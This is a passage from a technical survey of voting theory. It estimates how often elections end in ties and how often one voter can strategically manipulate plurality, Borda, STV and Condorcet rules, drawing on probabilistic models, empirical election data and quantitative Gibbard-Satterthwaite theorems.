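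- Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head results one at a time, from the largest majority to the smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Its two-way ties have the usual order 1/√n, but ties among many alternatives can be much more common than under Borda. Xia found upper and lower bounds for them, not an exact rate.
- Copeland's method has ties that do not die out at all. For odd k, and for any k up to m − 2, the probability of a k-way tie stays above a positive constant however many people vote.

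Ties persist under Copeland's rule because an alternative's score can take only a few values. As the previous section showed, one ballot cannot change such a tie when the majorities behind it are large, so the frequency of ties overstates how often a voter can matter under this rule.

Three-way ties are rare, but election law still needs a procedure for them. Xia quotes a section of Alabama's 2019 election code that requires the sheriff to draw lots to break a tie "between the two highest candidates" but does not cover a tie among three.

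### Impartial culture as a description of voters

Under impartial culture, every alternative has the same expected support. If a million people use plurality to choose among three candidates, each candidate gets a third of the votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 470 votes, or 0.05 percentage points. Real elections are rarely this close. In *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) use impartial culture alongside spatial models and ballots from Australia, Scotland and the United States to separate the effects of random preferences from those of ideology and actual voting behaviour.

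In 1952, Lionel Penrose, who pioneered the measurement of voting power, tested whether people vote independently. If each voter independently chooses either side with equal probability, the squared difference between the two sides' totals, divided by the number of voters, should average 1 over many elections. Le Breton and colleagues recount that Penrose found a far higher average in 26 American presidential elections and concluded that people vote in blocs.

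Gelman and colleagues estimated how the variance of a state's presidential result depends on the number of voters, n, assuming that it is proportional to n^(−θ). The exponent θ would be 1 if votes were independent and 0 if large states were no more predictable than small ones. Using elections from 1948 to 1988, they found a 95 per cent interval for θ of 0.09 to 0.36. Every state had more than 160,000 voters in 1992. With that many voters, coin-flip voting would move the vote share by only about 0.125 percentage points, whereas the state-level forecast errors were around 3 points.

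Ranked ballots show a similar gap between the model and real voters. PrefLib is a public library of preference data, and *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) places its elections on a map alongside artificial ones, with similar elections close together. Most of the real elections fall among three kinds of artificial election:

- in Euclidean models, voters and candidates are points in space, and each voter ranks the candidates by distance;
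- in Mallows models, votes scatter around one central ranking, and a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it reverses;
- in urn models, each vote makes further votes of the same kind more likely.

The *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) recommends these three models and real data for new experiments, and keeps impartial culture only for comparison with earlier papers. Impartial culture is similarly useful here as a baseline. It makes exact counting possible, but its 1/√n rate for two-way ties assumes an evenly divided electorate and independent voters, and large elections usually have neither.

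### Letting an adversary choose the leans

The semi-random model, which Xia calls smoothed, relaxes the assumption by allowing voters to differ. An imaginary adversary chooses each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a given set, and the voters then draw their rankings independently. Underlying preferences can still be correlated in any way, because the adversary can give similar voters similar distributions. Every distribution in the set must give every ranking at least some fixed positive probability. Impartial culture is the special case where the set contains only the uniform distribution.

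Suppose the adversary wants a tie among k alternatives. For scoring rules, Xia proved that the highest probability the adversary can achieve always takes one of three forms:

- zero, if no profile with n votes has such a tie;
- exponentially small in n, if such profiles exist but no mixture of the permitted distributions puts k alternatives level at the top;
- polynomially small, of order n^(−(k−1)/2), if some mixture does.

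The same three forms occur for STV and the Condorcet methods above, though the exact power of n varies. The probability of a tie under Copeland can again stay constant as n grows.

An election with two candidates shows the difference between the last two forms. If the set contains only a 55 per cent lean towards a and a 60 per cent lean towards a, every mixture favours a by at least 55 to 45, and the chance of a tie shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. If it contains a 60 per cent lean towards a and a 60 per cent lean towards b, the adversary can give one to each half of the electorate, which makes the average even. The chance of a tie among 10,000 voters is then about 0.8 per cent, the same as for coin flips. An adversary who wants to avoid ties can instead give every voter the lean towards a, which makes a tie exponentially unlikely.

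The semi-random model doesn't cover a lean drawn at random for the whole electorate, because such a lean makes the votes depend on one another in a way the adversary doesn't control. The intermediate figure of 1/n for two-way ties is therefore not among the three forms. It comes from averaging over many possible leans, most of which make a tie very unlikely and a few of which make it fairly likely, whereas the adversary picks the best or worst case. Xia notes that the semi-random model and impartial anonymous culture are each more general than the other in one respect.

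### How often real elections are tied

Xia counted ties in 307 sets of complete rankings that PrefLib classifies as election data. The rules in the results include veto, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places, and Coombs, which works like STV but eliminates the alternative with the most last places in each round.

| Voting rule | Share of PrefLib profiles with a tie |
|---|---|
| Borda | 1.6% |
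| Copeland | 2.6% |
| Plurality | 4.6% |
| Maximin, Schulze and ranked pairs | 6.8% each |
| STV | 7.5% |
| Coombs | 10.4% |
| Veto | 31.3% |

The veto ties mostly come from profiles with more alternatives than voters. If ten people rank twelve alternatives, at least two alternatives are nobody's last choice, and these tie for the win. Copeland's low tie rate is the opposite of what impartial culture predicts, which Xia attributes to real preferences being unlike random ones. Some of the profiles don't come from real elections, and Xia warns against drawing conclusions from them about presidential contests. They are better evidence of how rules differ than of how often large electorates tie.

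Elections to the U.S. House of Representatives give a better test of size. Gelman and colleagues counted 20,597 of them from 1900 to 1992.

| Winning margin | Number of House elections |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 votes | 6 |
| Fewer than 100 votes | 49 |
| Fewer than 500 votes | 293 |
| Fewer than 1,000 votes | 585 |

Gelman and colleagues take 200,000 votes as typical for such an election. If all those voters flipped coins, about 97 per cent of elections would end with a margin below 1,000 votes, but the actual share was under 3 per cent. The counts in the table grow roughly in proportion to the margin, by about 0.6 elections for every extra vote. We would expect this if the lean is uncertain, because a smooth density is nearly flat over such a narrow range. Extrapolating to a single vote, Gelman and colleagues put the chance that one vote decides a randomly chosen House election at about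 0.5/20,597, or one in 41,000.

Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, instead counted votes cast for a candidate who tied or won by one vote. These made up one in 89,000 votes in congressional elections and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections, which have fewer voters. They also found that one-vote margins are less frequent in larger elections. Their measure counts pivotal voters even if they had no reason to change their ballots. Mulligan and Hunter found that recounts and other special procedures for narrow margins affect how often a vote is pivotal.

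Evidence from elsewhere also fits the assumption that the electorate's lean is uncertain. *Voter Turnouts Govern Key Electoral Statistics* (Pal, Kumar and Santhanam, 2025) uses a model in which each candidate gets a random weight between 0 and 1 and attracts votes in proportion to it. With three candidates, the density of the winning margin, as a share of turnout, is 5 at zero, so a one-vote margin should occur in about 5/n of elections with n voters, or one in 2,000 for 10,000 voters. The model's curve matches Indian results at every level, from polling booths with about a thousand voters to constituencies with about a million. In earlier work, the same team found a similar match across 34 countries. The comparison divides all margins by their average, so it supports the shape of the curve more than the exact figure of 5.

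### The chance of deciding a presidential election

A vote in a U.S. presidential election is decisive only if the voter's state is tied or within one vote of a tie and that state's electoral votes decide the national result. Each state has a set number of electoral votes and nearly always gives them all to the candidate who wins the state. Gelman and colleagues estimated the probability of each condition with a forecasting model based on polls, the economy and past results. They treated the second as conditional on the first, because a tie in strongly Republican Utah would probably mean a Democratic landslide elsewhere.

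The estimated chance that a single vote would decide the 1992 US presidential election was about one in 10 million in a typical state, rising to one in 3.5 million in Vermont. In the landslide years of 1964, 1972 and 1984, it was on the order of one in hundreds of millions. The size of the state makes little difference, because a larger state is less likely to be tied, but its greater number of electoral votes is more likely to decide the election if it is.

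They also considered a national popular vote in 1992, with a forecast Democratic share of 51.5 per cent, a standard deviation of 5.6 points and about 92 million voters. The chance of an exact tie was one in 13.3 million. For the same electorate, the formulas for the three simple models give very different results:

| Model of the 1992 popular vote | Chance of an exact tie |
|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 1 in 12,000 |
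| Forecast with its uncertainty | 1 in 13.3 million |
| Lean drawn uniformly | 1 in 92 million |
| Lean known to be exactly 51.5% | about 10^−18,000 |

The uniform lean is the crudest of these models because it makes a presidential candidate as likely to get 5 per cent of the vote as 50 per cent, which is unrealistic. Its estimate is still within a factor of seven of the forecast.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, repeated the exercise a week before the 2008 election, using state forecasts based on the latest polls. A vote in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about one chance in 10 million of deciding the presidency. The national average was one in 60 million. Later forecast-based estimates for Pennsylvania were higher, at about one in 2 million in 2016 and one in 3 million in 2024.

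Smaller elections are sometimes tied or decided by one vote. Michigan Public's *Why Every Vote Matters* (2018) reports more than a dozen such American races in twenty years, including a Republican primary for the Washington state house that Kevin Entze lost by one vote out of more than 11,700. *These 400 Elections Over 2 Years* (Lucas, 2022) reports that the Public Interest Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns on election integrity, found more than 400 in 2021 and 2022 alone. The second count is probably so much larger because it includes many more small local contests. Neither count can be converted to a rate without the total number of elections held.

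## How often can a single voter manipulate the common rules?

Under impartial culture, the chance that some voter can manipulate an election shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as does the chance of a two-way tie. This holds for plurality, Borda, instant-runoff voting and the usual Condorcet methods. For plurality with three candidates, a short calculation gives the constant of proportionality.

### Plurality with three candidates

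Let N_a, N_b and N_c be the numbers of first places, with ties broken alphabetically, and take a and b first. Each ballot raises the difference D = N_a − N_b by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it alone, with probability 1/3 each, so D has mean 0 and variance 2n/3. When n is large, any particular value of D close to zero has a probability of about

1/√(2π × 2n/3) ≈ 0.489/√n.

Manipulation is possible at two of these values. If D = 0, a wins on the tie-breaker and some of c's supporters can elect b. If D = −1, b wins by one vote and some of them can elect a. In both cases c must be behind. With a and b level, c is behind if it has less than a third of the votes and ahead if it has more, and these are about equally likely. The pair a and b therefore contributes 2 × 1/2 × 0.489/√n. There are three such pairs, so

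P(manipulable) ≈ 3 × 0.489/√n ≈ 1.47/√n,

or 1.5 per cent with 10,000 voters.

At a manipulable profile, the candidate in third place has nearly a third of the votes, and about half of these voters prefer the runner-up to the winner. Any one of them could change the result, so about n/6 voters can manipulate, or nearly 1,700 out of 10,000. Multiplying the two figures gives the expected number of manipulators:

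1.47/√n × n/6 ≈ 0.24√n,

which is 24 voters for an electorate of 10,000.

The calculation makes two simplifications that matter only in a small electorate. It counts some profiles twice when all three candidates are nearly tied, and it assumes that the third candidate always has a supporter with the right second choice.

| Voters | Actual share of manipulable profiles | 1.47/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 84.6% |
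| 10 | 28.4% | 46.4% |
| 100 | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.46% | 1.47% |

With three voters, the formula's estimate is five times too high. Most near-ties among so few people leave the third candidate with no supporters, so nobody has a reason to switch.

### Rarer opportunities, more manipulators

If an electorate grows from 10,000 to a million voters, the share of manipulable profiles falls tenfold, from 1.5 to 0.15 per cent. But the number of voters who can manipulate at such a profile rises a hundredfold, from about 1,700 to about 167,000. The expected number of manipulators therefore rises tenfold, from 24 to 244.

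These are averages over many elections with no potential manipulators and a few with a very large number. A given voter's chance of being able to manipulate is 0.24/√n, which falls from one in 400 to one in 4,000 as the electorate grows. The average number of potential manipulators still rises, because the number of voters grows faster than each voter's chance falls.

This growth depends on impartial culture. Under impartial anonymous culture, where every tally of the six rankings is equally likely, the same kind of calculation gives a manipulable share of about 3.06/n, or 0.03 per cent for 10,000 voters. Multiplying a probability of order 1/n by a number of voters of order n gives a constant, so the expected number of manipulators settles at about 0.31 however large the electorate is. Slinko's *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* gives the same two rates for individual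 manipulation, 1/√n under impartial culture and 1/n under impartial anonymous culture. If the electorate has a known lean, the probability falls exponentially and the expected number of manipulators goes to zero.

### Is Borda easier to manipulate than plurality?

With three alternatives and a large electorate, Borda has fewer manipulable profiles than plurality, despite its reputation for inviting dishonest ballots. A ballot raises or lowers a's lead over b by 1 point with probability 1/3 each, and by 2 points with probability 1/6 each. The variance is therefore 2 per ballot, so any particular lead close to zero has a probability of about 1/√(4πn), or 0.282/√n. The figure for plurality was higher, at 0.489/√n, because its scores are less spread out.

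A false Borda ballot can take only one point off a rival's lead here, so two values of the lead matter for each pair of candidates, as under plurality. This makes the share of manipulable profiles about 0.85/√n. More voters can manipulate each such profile than under plurality, because those with either of two of the six rankings can do so, and they make up a third of the electorate.

| Measure, for three alternatives and large n | Plurality | Borda |
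|---|---|---|
| Share of manipulable profiles | 1.47/√n | 0.85/√n |
| Voters who can manipulate at such a profile | n/6 | n/3 |
| Expected number of manipulators | 0.24√n | 0.28√n |
| One voter's manipulation power | 0.08/√n | 0.05/√n |

Borda does better than plurality on the first measure and worse on the third. It also does better on manipulation power, because only one of the six possible ballots works for a Borda manipulator, while two work under plurality. The differences are small on every measure, and neither rule is clearly safer.

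Aleskerov and colleagues also found plurality the most manipulable rule they compared, under impartial anonymous culture and with no tie-breaker. Nanson's procedure, which repeatedly eliminates alternatives with low Borda scores, was the least manipulable for three alternatives, and instant-runoff voting was a close second. Much of the newer work comparing rules is about manipulation by groups. Durand's *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) covers all the standard ranking-based rules, but a rule that resists coalitions well does not necessarily give single voters the fewest opportunities to manipulate.

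### Small electorates

Formulas for large n are of little use for a committee. *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation* (Nitzan, 1985) studies individual manipulation under impartial culture for plurality, Borda and a more flexible system of awarding points. For each rule, manipulation becomes more common as the number of alternatives grows and less common as the number of voters grows, but the decline with more voters begins only once the electorate is large enough.

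Plurality shows why the second finding is qualified. With three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking, 4 of the 36 two-voter profiles are manipulable, or 11 per cent. The share rises to 17 per cent with three voters and 28 per cent with ten, before it starts to fall. It is low in very small electorates because few voters can exploit a near-tie, even though near-ties are common.

Nitzan also found that a change in one voter's preferences alters the Borda winner more often than the plurality winner, whatever the size of the electorate. But Borda is reliably more manipulable than plurality only when there are few voters. In the exact counts, Borda's share is 39 per cent with two voters and 24 per cent with three, against plurality's 11 and 17 per cent, but plurality's share is higher in large electorates.

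A fourth alternative makes a big difference to how often Borda can be manipulated. Kelly found that 348 of the 576 two-voter profiles, or 60 per cent, are then manipulable.

Kelly's random rules were far more manipulable than Borda in every class of this size, but the gap mostly disappears when the rules must meet basic conditions. Kelly drew another 50,000 two-voter rules for three alternatives, this time requiring that a rule never elect an alternative if both voters prefer the same other one. The average number of manipulable profiles fell from about 31 to 16.5 out of 36, not far above Borda's 14. Kelly then sampled 1,000 rules under which moving the winner up a ballot can never make it lose. Their average was 13.4, slightly better than Borda's, but this figure is only a rough guide because Kelly could not show that the sampling method gave every such rule an equal chance. Even so, much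 of Borda's apparent advantage over random rules seems to come from meeting basic conditions that most proposed voting rules also meet.

Requiring a rule to treat all voters alike (anonymity) or all alternatives alike (neutrality) helps much less. The average was 30.6 for anonymous rules and 31 for neutral ones. For the neutral rules, Kelly could examine all 727 that are non-dictatorial instead of a sample.

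### Proving that manipulation becomes rare

Pattanaik conjectured in the 1970s that one voter is less likely to be able to manipulate an election as the number of voters grows. As Xia recounts, Pazner and Wesley proved in *Cheatproofness Properties of the Plurality Rule in Large Societies* (1975; journal version 1978) that under plurality and impartial culture, the probability goes to zero as the number of voters grows. Peleg's *A note on manipulability of large voting schemes* (1979) extended this result to a broad class of rules that includes all scoring rules, which award a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. Peleg's result also allows some rankings to be more popular than others, as long as the voters' rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution and every ranking has a positive probability.

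These results did not establish how fast the probability falls. Fristrup and Keiding (1989), in *Asymptotical Strategy-Proofness of Scoring Methods*, gave a rate of 1/√n for scoring rules. They counted a profile as a failure if a voter could manipulate it or if the rule left the winner undefined, so their figure includes ties. Slinko (2002), in *On asymptotic strategy-proofness of the plurality and the run-off rules*, proved an upper bound of K/√n for plurality and plurality with a run-off, where K does not depend on n. For plurality, Slinko also proved a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant. For three candidates, the plurality calculation above gives a constant of 1.47, which lies between the constants in Slinko's two bounds. Slinko proved an upper bound of the same form for a wider range of familiar rules in *On Asymptotic Strategy-Proofness of Classical Social Choice Rules*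 (2000).

A short counting argument proves the upper bound for Borda and every other scoring rule that gives each place on the ballot more points than the one below it. Slinko first chooses two alternatives, a and b, and fixes how each voter ranks everything except a. Each voter can then insert a at any of m places, so there are m^n possible profiles.

If two of these profiles give a the same lead over b, neither can rank a at least as high as the other does on every ballot and higher on some. Moving a up always raises its score and never raises b's, so it would increase a's lead. A 1969 theorem by the mathematician I. Anderson then shows that at most a constant times m^n/√n of these profiles have any given lead.

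The probability of any exact lead is therefore at most a constant times 1/√n. One ballot can overturn only a limited number of leads, and the number of pairs of alternatives is fixed, so the probabilities of all these cases add up to at most a larger constant times 1/√n.

### Voters who resemble their neighbours

*The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules* (Baharad and Neeman, 2002) drops the assumption that voters are independent. It places voters in a sequence where those close together may have similar preferences, provided the similarity fades quickly with distance. Each voter, taken alone, is still equally likely to hold any ranking.

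Under a scoring rule, a's lead over b then has a standard deviation of about σ√n points, where σ depends on the points and on how closely neighbours agree. A single voter can change the winner only if the lead lies in a range of fixed width w. A normal approximation puts the probability of this at no more than about

w/(σ√(2πn)).

Agreement between neighbours increases σ and so lowers the probability, but does not change the rate. This is consistent with the result for two-candidate ties when voters resemble only their own households. It does not cover a swing across the whole electorate, which makes voters similar however far apart they are.

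The last step of Baharad and Neeman's proof is not fully justified, because it uses a central limit theorem, which describes the overall shape of the distribution but does not by itself establish the probability of a few individual scores. Slinko's counting argument avoids this problem when voters are independent.

In Baharad and Neeman's table for Borda with three alternatives, the chance of a close result between one chosen pair falls from 22.5 per cent with about six voters to 7.9 per cent with about 50. This chance includes cases where the third alternative is ahead of both. The actual share of manipulable profiles is higher, at about 12 per cent for 50 voters, because any of the three pairs may be close at the top.

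The conclusion does not extend to every Condorcet method. The share of profiles that have a Condorcet winner and are manipulable falls at the usual rate. But with three alternatives and a large electorate, about 8.8 per cent of profiles have no Condorcet winner under impartial culture, and whether a single voter can manipulate those profiles depends on the method's fallback procedure. A single voter can rarely manipulate Copeland's method because one ballot can rarely reverse a majority.

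Baharad and Neeman construct a rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one but still gives individual voters frequent opportunities to manipulate. It applies to three alternatives and an odd number of voters. If there is no Condorcet winner, it elects a when an even number of voters rank a first, and b when an odd number do. When a wins in this way, a voter who prefers b to a can elect b by ranking a first, because this makes the number odd. Nearly all of the elections with no Condorcet winner, 8.8 per cent of the total, remain manipulable however many people vote.

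### One rate for nearly all familiar rules

By the early 2000s, the upper bound of 1/√n covered most common rules, but manipulation might have been much rarer than that. For Borda and STV, the best lower bound for a single voter, from the general theorem of Mossel and Rácz, was of order 1/n^67. Ignoring constants, the probability for 10,000 voters could have been anywhere between 10^−268 and 1 per cent.

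Xia closed this gap in *The Impact of a Coalition*. For any fixed number of alternatives, three or more, and a large enough electorate under impartial culture, the probability that some single voter can manipulate is Θ(1/√n) under

- every scoring rule with whole-number points, including plurality, Borda and veto;
- STV;
- maximin, Schulze, ranked pairs and Copeland, all with a fixed order for breaking ties.

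The proof treats an election as a point in space. If the coordinates are numbers of voters instead of shares, random voting scatters the point over a distance of order √n in every direction. One ballot can change the winner in a thin layer around a boundary. This layer extends along the boundary as far as the scatter does, so only its thickness limits the probability that the point lands in it. The thickness is constant, so that probability is of order 1/√n.

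For the lower bound, Xia also had to show that this layer contains profiles where a voter wants to change the winner. For scoring rules, Xia constructs a profile where one voter can gain by changing the winner, and shows that similar profiles make up enough of the layer to give the bound.

The upper bound of O(1/√n) applies to every generalized scoring rule. The lower bound cannot apply to all of them, because the class includes a rule that always elects the same candidate, which nobody can manipulate. Baharad and Neeman's odd-or-even method is outside the class, because no fixed set of hyperplanes can separate odd numbers from even ones, so the upper bound does not apply to it.

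Xia's theorem gives the common rules the same rate, but their constants may differ, so it does not rank them. The constants in Xia's bounds can be exponentially large in the number of alternatives, so the theorem is most informative about elections with few alternatives and many voters. For a committee choosing from a long list, a count like Kelly's is more informative.

### When an adversary chooses the leans

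Xia proved these results in the semi-random model, where an adversary assigns each voter a distribution over rankings from a permitted set. If some mixture of the permitted distributions makes all rankings equally likely, the highest probability of manipulation the adversary can achieve under the rules listed above is again Θ(1/√n), at most a constant factor higher than under impartial culture.

In one of Xia's examples, the voters use Borda with three alternatives, and there are two permitted distributions. One favours a and the other favours c:

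| Distribution | abc, acb, bca | bac, cab, cba | Average points per ballot (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours a | 1/4 each | 1/12 each | 1.17, 1.00, 0.83 |
| Favours c | 1/12 each | 1/4 each | 0.83, 1.00, 1.17 |

If the adversary gives each distribution to half of the voters, all three alternatives have the same expected score, and the chance of a manipulable profile is of order 1/√n. But a leads b by 1,667 points on average if all 10,000 voters draw from the distribution that favours a. The standard deviation of this lead is about 157 points, so the chance that a and b finish within a point of each other is below 10^−26.

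In general, the probability that a single voter can manipulate is exponentially small, or zero if no manipulable profile exists, when no average that the adversary can produce by mixing the permitted distributions lies on a boundary where a manipulation could change the winner. The expected result is then a fixed share of the electorate away from any such boundary. Measured in votes, that distance grows in proportion to n, while random variation grows only like √n.

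Under any generalized scoring rule, the probability in this model is still at most of order 1/√n. The adversary can choose the leans that most favour a manipulator but cannot control the random variation that remains.

### When an adversary alters ballots

In Xia's other extension, a second adversary sees the voters' rankings after they are drawn and changes up to a fixed share ψ of them. The altered rankings then count as the voters' true preferences. For the rules and distributions that gave Θ(1/√n), the probability that a single voter can manipulate the election becomes Θ(1), so it stays above some positive constant however many people vote.

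In a plurality election with a million voters and three candidates, for example, the gap between two candidates has a standard deviation of about 816 votes under impartial culture. An adversary who may alter 1 per cent of the ballots can move 10,000 votes from one candidate to another, which changes the gap by 20,000. That is nearly always enough to produce exactly the near-tie a manipulator needs. A larger electorate makes the adversary's task easier, because the number of ballots they may alter grows in proportion to the number of voters, n, while the typical gap grows only like √n.

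In some elections, the probability does not become constant. Suppose that each voter's first choice is a with probability 45 per cent, b with 35 per cent and c with 20 per cent. Moving 5 per cent of all ballots from a to b would close the gap. An adversary who may alter 6 per cent of ballots can almost always produce a near-tie between a and b. If they may alter only 4 per cent, a will almost always stay clearly ahead, and the chance of a manipulable profile is exponentially small.

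Xia calls both adversaries "virtual" and uses them to describe the worst way in which votes could arise, including strong correlations that independent draws rule out, rather than a person who tampers with an election. The constant probability shows that the 1/√n rate depends on chance alone deciding the last few votes, since manipulable profiles could become common if even a small share of ballots happened to fall in the worst possible way. It does not estimate how often real elections are manipulable.

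### Electing the last-placed alternative

Most successful manipulations replace the winner with a close runner-up. Xia also considered voters who cast false ballots to elect the alternative that would otherwise have come last. Under a scoring rule, this works only if all m alternatives have nearly equal scores, which requires m − 1 near-ties instead of one.

For groups above a certain fixed size, the probability of such a manipulation is Θ(1/n^((m−1)/2)) under impartial culture and every whole-number scoring rule except veto, which makes it impossible. This is of order 1/n with three alternatives and 1/n² with five. Because the theorem requires a minimum group size, it does not guarantee that a single voter can ever manipulate in this way. The upper bound still applies to a single voter, because a group of any size up to a fixed limit can succeed at least as often as one voter.

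Under plurality, a single voter can sometimes elect the candidate who would otherwise come last. Suppose 10,001 people vote, and candidate a gets 3,333 votes while b and c get 3,334 each. Ties are broken alphabetically, so b wins. If one of c's supporters who prefers a to b switches to a, then a ties with b on 3,334 votes and wins the tie-break. No other division of first places among the three candidates would let a single voter elect the last-placed one. The chance of this exact result is about one in 12,000, whereas about one profile in 68 is manipulable in some way.

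## Could some other rule make manipulation vanishingly rare?

Under the common rules, the share of manipulable profiles falls only as fast as 1/√n. In 2008, Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan asked in *Elections Can be Manipulated Often* whether some other rule could make the share tiny, "perhaps exponentially small". If the share halved with every extra voter, the rule would still be manipulable, as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem requires, but with a few hundred voters nobody would ever see it manipulated.

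If votes are independent and uniformly random, no rule can make manipulation vanishingly rare unless it is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. For any other rule, the manipulable share cannot fall faster than some inverse polynomial in n. Several research groups proved this in stages between 2008 and 2015, in results known as quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems.

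### Why nearly trivial rules are excluded

A bad rule can make manipulation exponentially rare. Suppose voter 1's favourite of three alternatives wins unless all the other voters rank the same alternative first, in which case that alternative wins. This is not quite a dictatorship, so someone must be able to manipulate it. Suppose voter 1 ranks a first and all the others rank b first, except for one voter with the ranking c, b, a. That voter can elect b instead of a by ranking b first. The probability of this situation is (n − 1)/3^(n−1), which is 0.05 per cent with ten voters and below 10^−45 with a hundred.

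The theorems exclude such rules by requiring a minimum distance from the trivial ones. The distance between two rules is the fraction of profiles at which they elect different winners. A rule is ε-far from a class of rules if its distance from every member is at least ε. The rule above differs from a dictatorship at only 2/3^(n−1) of profiles, so for any fixed ε > 0 it is not ε-far from the dictatorships once n is large enough.

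Treating all voters alike does not solve the problem. In *Anonymous Voting and Minimal Manipulability*, Maus, Peters and Storcken found that no anonymous rule that uses only first choices and lets every alternative win has fewer manipulable profiles than a "unanimity rule with status quo". Such a rule is very close to one that ignores the ballots, because it elects a fixed alternative unless every voter ranks the same other alternative first. With three alternatives and n voters, its manipulable share is n/3^n, or 0.02 per cent with ten voters.

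The theorems define trivial rules differently. Most use a wide class, which contains every rule that depends on only one voter's ballot or has at most two possible winners. Some of these rules are highly manipulable, such as the one that always elects the first voter's least preferred alternative. Mossel and Rácz use a narrower class that contains only the rules nobody can manipulate. Plurality and Borda are far from both classes. With three alternatives, a rule's distance from the nearest rule with at most two possible winners is the probability that the alternative that wins least often is elected, which is about 1/3 under plurality.

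### Three alternatives

The 2008 theorem covers neutral rules with three alternatives. A voter's manipulation power is their chance of gaining from a random ballot. If such a rule is ε-far from a dictatorship, the manipulation powers of all n voters add up to at least C'ε², where the constant C' does not depend on n or the rule.

In their 2011 paper, Friedgut and colleagues removed the neutrality condition. They showed that the sum is at least Cε^6 for any rule with three alternatives that is ε-far from the wide class. Their proof gives an extremely small C, so this version is informative only for very large electorates. The constant for neutral rules is larger.

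Dividing the sum by n gives the chance that a randomly chosen voter gains from a random ballot, so this chance is at least Cε^6/n. At least one voter has a manipulation power this high. The share of manipulable profiles is therefore also at least Cε^6/n, because it cannot be lower than any one voter's manipulation power. The expected number of voters who can manipulate is at least the sum itself, so it cannot go to zero as the electorate grows, whatever the rule.

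No better bound on the sum is possible for rules in general. Suppose the first three voters choose the winner by plurality and the rule ignores everyone else. The expected number of manipulators is then 2/9 however many people vote, because each of the three has a fixed chance of being able to manipulate. Under ordinary plurality, a voter's chance shrinks as the electorate grows. Friedgut and colleagues left open whether a rule could keep every voter's power down to order 1/n.

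### More than three alternatives

Xia and Conitzer extended the method to any fixed number of alternatives in *A Sufficient Condition for Voting Rules to Be Frequently Manipulable* (2008). They proved that a random manipulation succeeds with probability Ω(1/n) if the rule meets five conditions, which Friedgut and colleagues summarize:

- copying every ballot the same number of times does not change the winner;
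- the rule is anonymous;
- every alternative can win;
- adding one ballot of each possible ranking does not change the winner;
- the rule meets a complex stability condition, under which certain outcomes survive even if a small fixed share of voters all submit a particular ranking.

All scoring rules meet these conditions, as do STV, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs. Since a random manipulation can succeed only at a manipulable profile, the share of manipulable profiles under these rules is also Ω(1/n). This is much stronger than the general bound of order 1/n^67, which Xia later gave as the previous lower bound for Borda and STV. The gap Xia closed for those two rules was therefore only between 1/n and 1/√n.

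Dobzinski and Procaccia (2008), in *Frequent Manipulability of Elections*, allowed any number of alternatives m but only two voters. They also required that the rule never elect an alternative when both voters prefer the same other alternative to it. If such a rule is ε-far from a dictatorship, a random manipulation succeeds with probability at least ε/m^8. This bound can be far below the true rate. Two-voter Borda with three alternatives differs from a dictatorship of either voter at 13 of the 36 profiles, so the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 0.0055 per cent, but the true rate is 3.2 per cent, almost 600 times higher.

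Mossel and Rácz point out that the unanimity condition is stronger than it looks, because it ensures that every alternative wins with probability at least 1/m², the chance that both voters rank it first. The result does not extend easily to larger electorates, because fixing all but two of the ballots in a rule that meets the condition can produce a two-voter rule that does not.

Isaksson and colleagues proved the first theorem for any number of voters that also stays polynomial in the number of alternatives. If a rule is neutral, has at least four alternatives and is ε-far from depending on only one voter, its manipulable share is at least

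ε² / (10^4 n³ m^30).

Requiring neutrality excludes many rules that people use. With four alternatives and an even number of voters, no rule can be both neutral and anonymous, so the theorem covers plurality only if the tie-breaker favours certain voters, for example by following the first voter's ranking. Mossel and Rácz add that some elections are not neutral because a candidate on the ballot cannot win. They mention a Philadelphia judicial candidate who was not a lawyer, and a dead man who received 828 votes in a 2010 New York State Senate election.

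Their own theorem has no such restriction. For any rule with at least three alternatives that is ε-far from the narrow class, the manipulable share is at least

ε^15 / (10^39 n^67 m^166).

Most of the large exponent comes from using the narrow class. They first prove a bound of ε^5/(10^9 n^7 m^46) for rules that are ε-far from the wide class. They then show that a rule close to the wide class either is close to a rule that nobody can manipulate or has many manipulable profiles. The bound with n^7 already applies to plurality, Borda and the other common rules, because they are far from both classes.

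Mossel and Rácz also needed a theorem for a single voter. A one-voter rule is immune to manipulation only if it elects the voter's favourite from some fixed set of alternatives. With ten alternatives there are 1,023 such rules, one for each non-empty set. If a one-voter rule is ε-far from all of them, the voter can gain by lying for at least a fraction ε³/(10^5 m^16) of the possible rankings.

| Theorem | Rules covered | What it bounds | Lower bound |
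|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues, 2008 | Neutral, three alternatives | Sum of manipulation powers | C'ε² |
| Friedgut and colleagues, 2011 | All, three alternatives | Sum of manipulation powers | Cε^6 |
| Xia and Conitzer | Five conditions, fixed m | Success rate of a random manipulation | Ω(1/n) |
| Dobzinski and Procaccia | Two voters, unanimity condition | Success rate of a random manipulation | ε/m^8 |
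| Isaksson and colleagues | Neutral, m ≥ 4 | Share of manipulable profiles | ε²/(10^4 n³ m^30) |
| Mossel and Rácz | All, m ≥ 3 | Share of manipulable profiles | ε^15/(10^39 n^67 m^166) |

### What the numbers mean

The table below gives the bounds on the share of manipulable profiles for four alternatives and ε = 0.1. The last row shows a share that halves with every extra voter.

| | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
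|---|---|---|
| Isaksson and colleagues, neutral rules | 10^−30 | 10^−36 |
| Mossel and Rácz, ε-far from the wide class | 2 × 10^−56 | 2 × 10^−70 |
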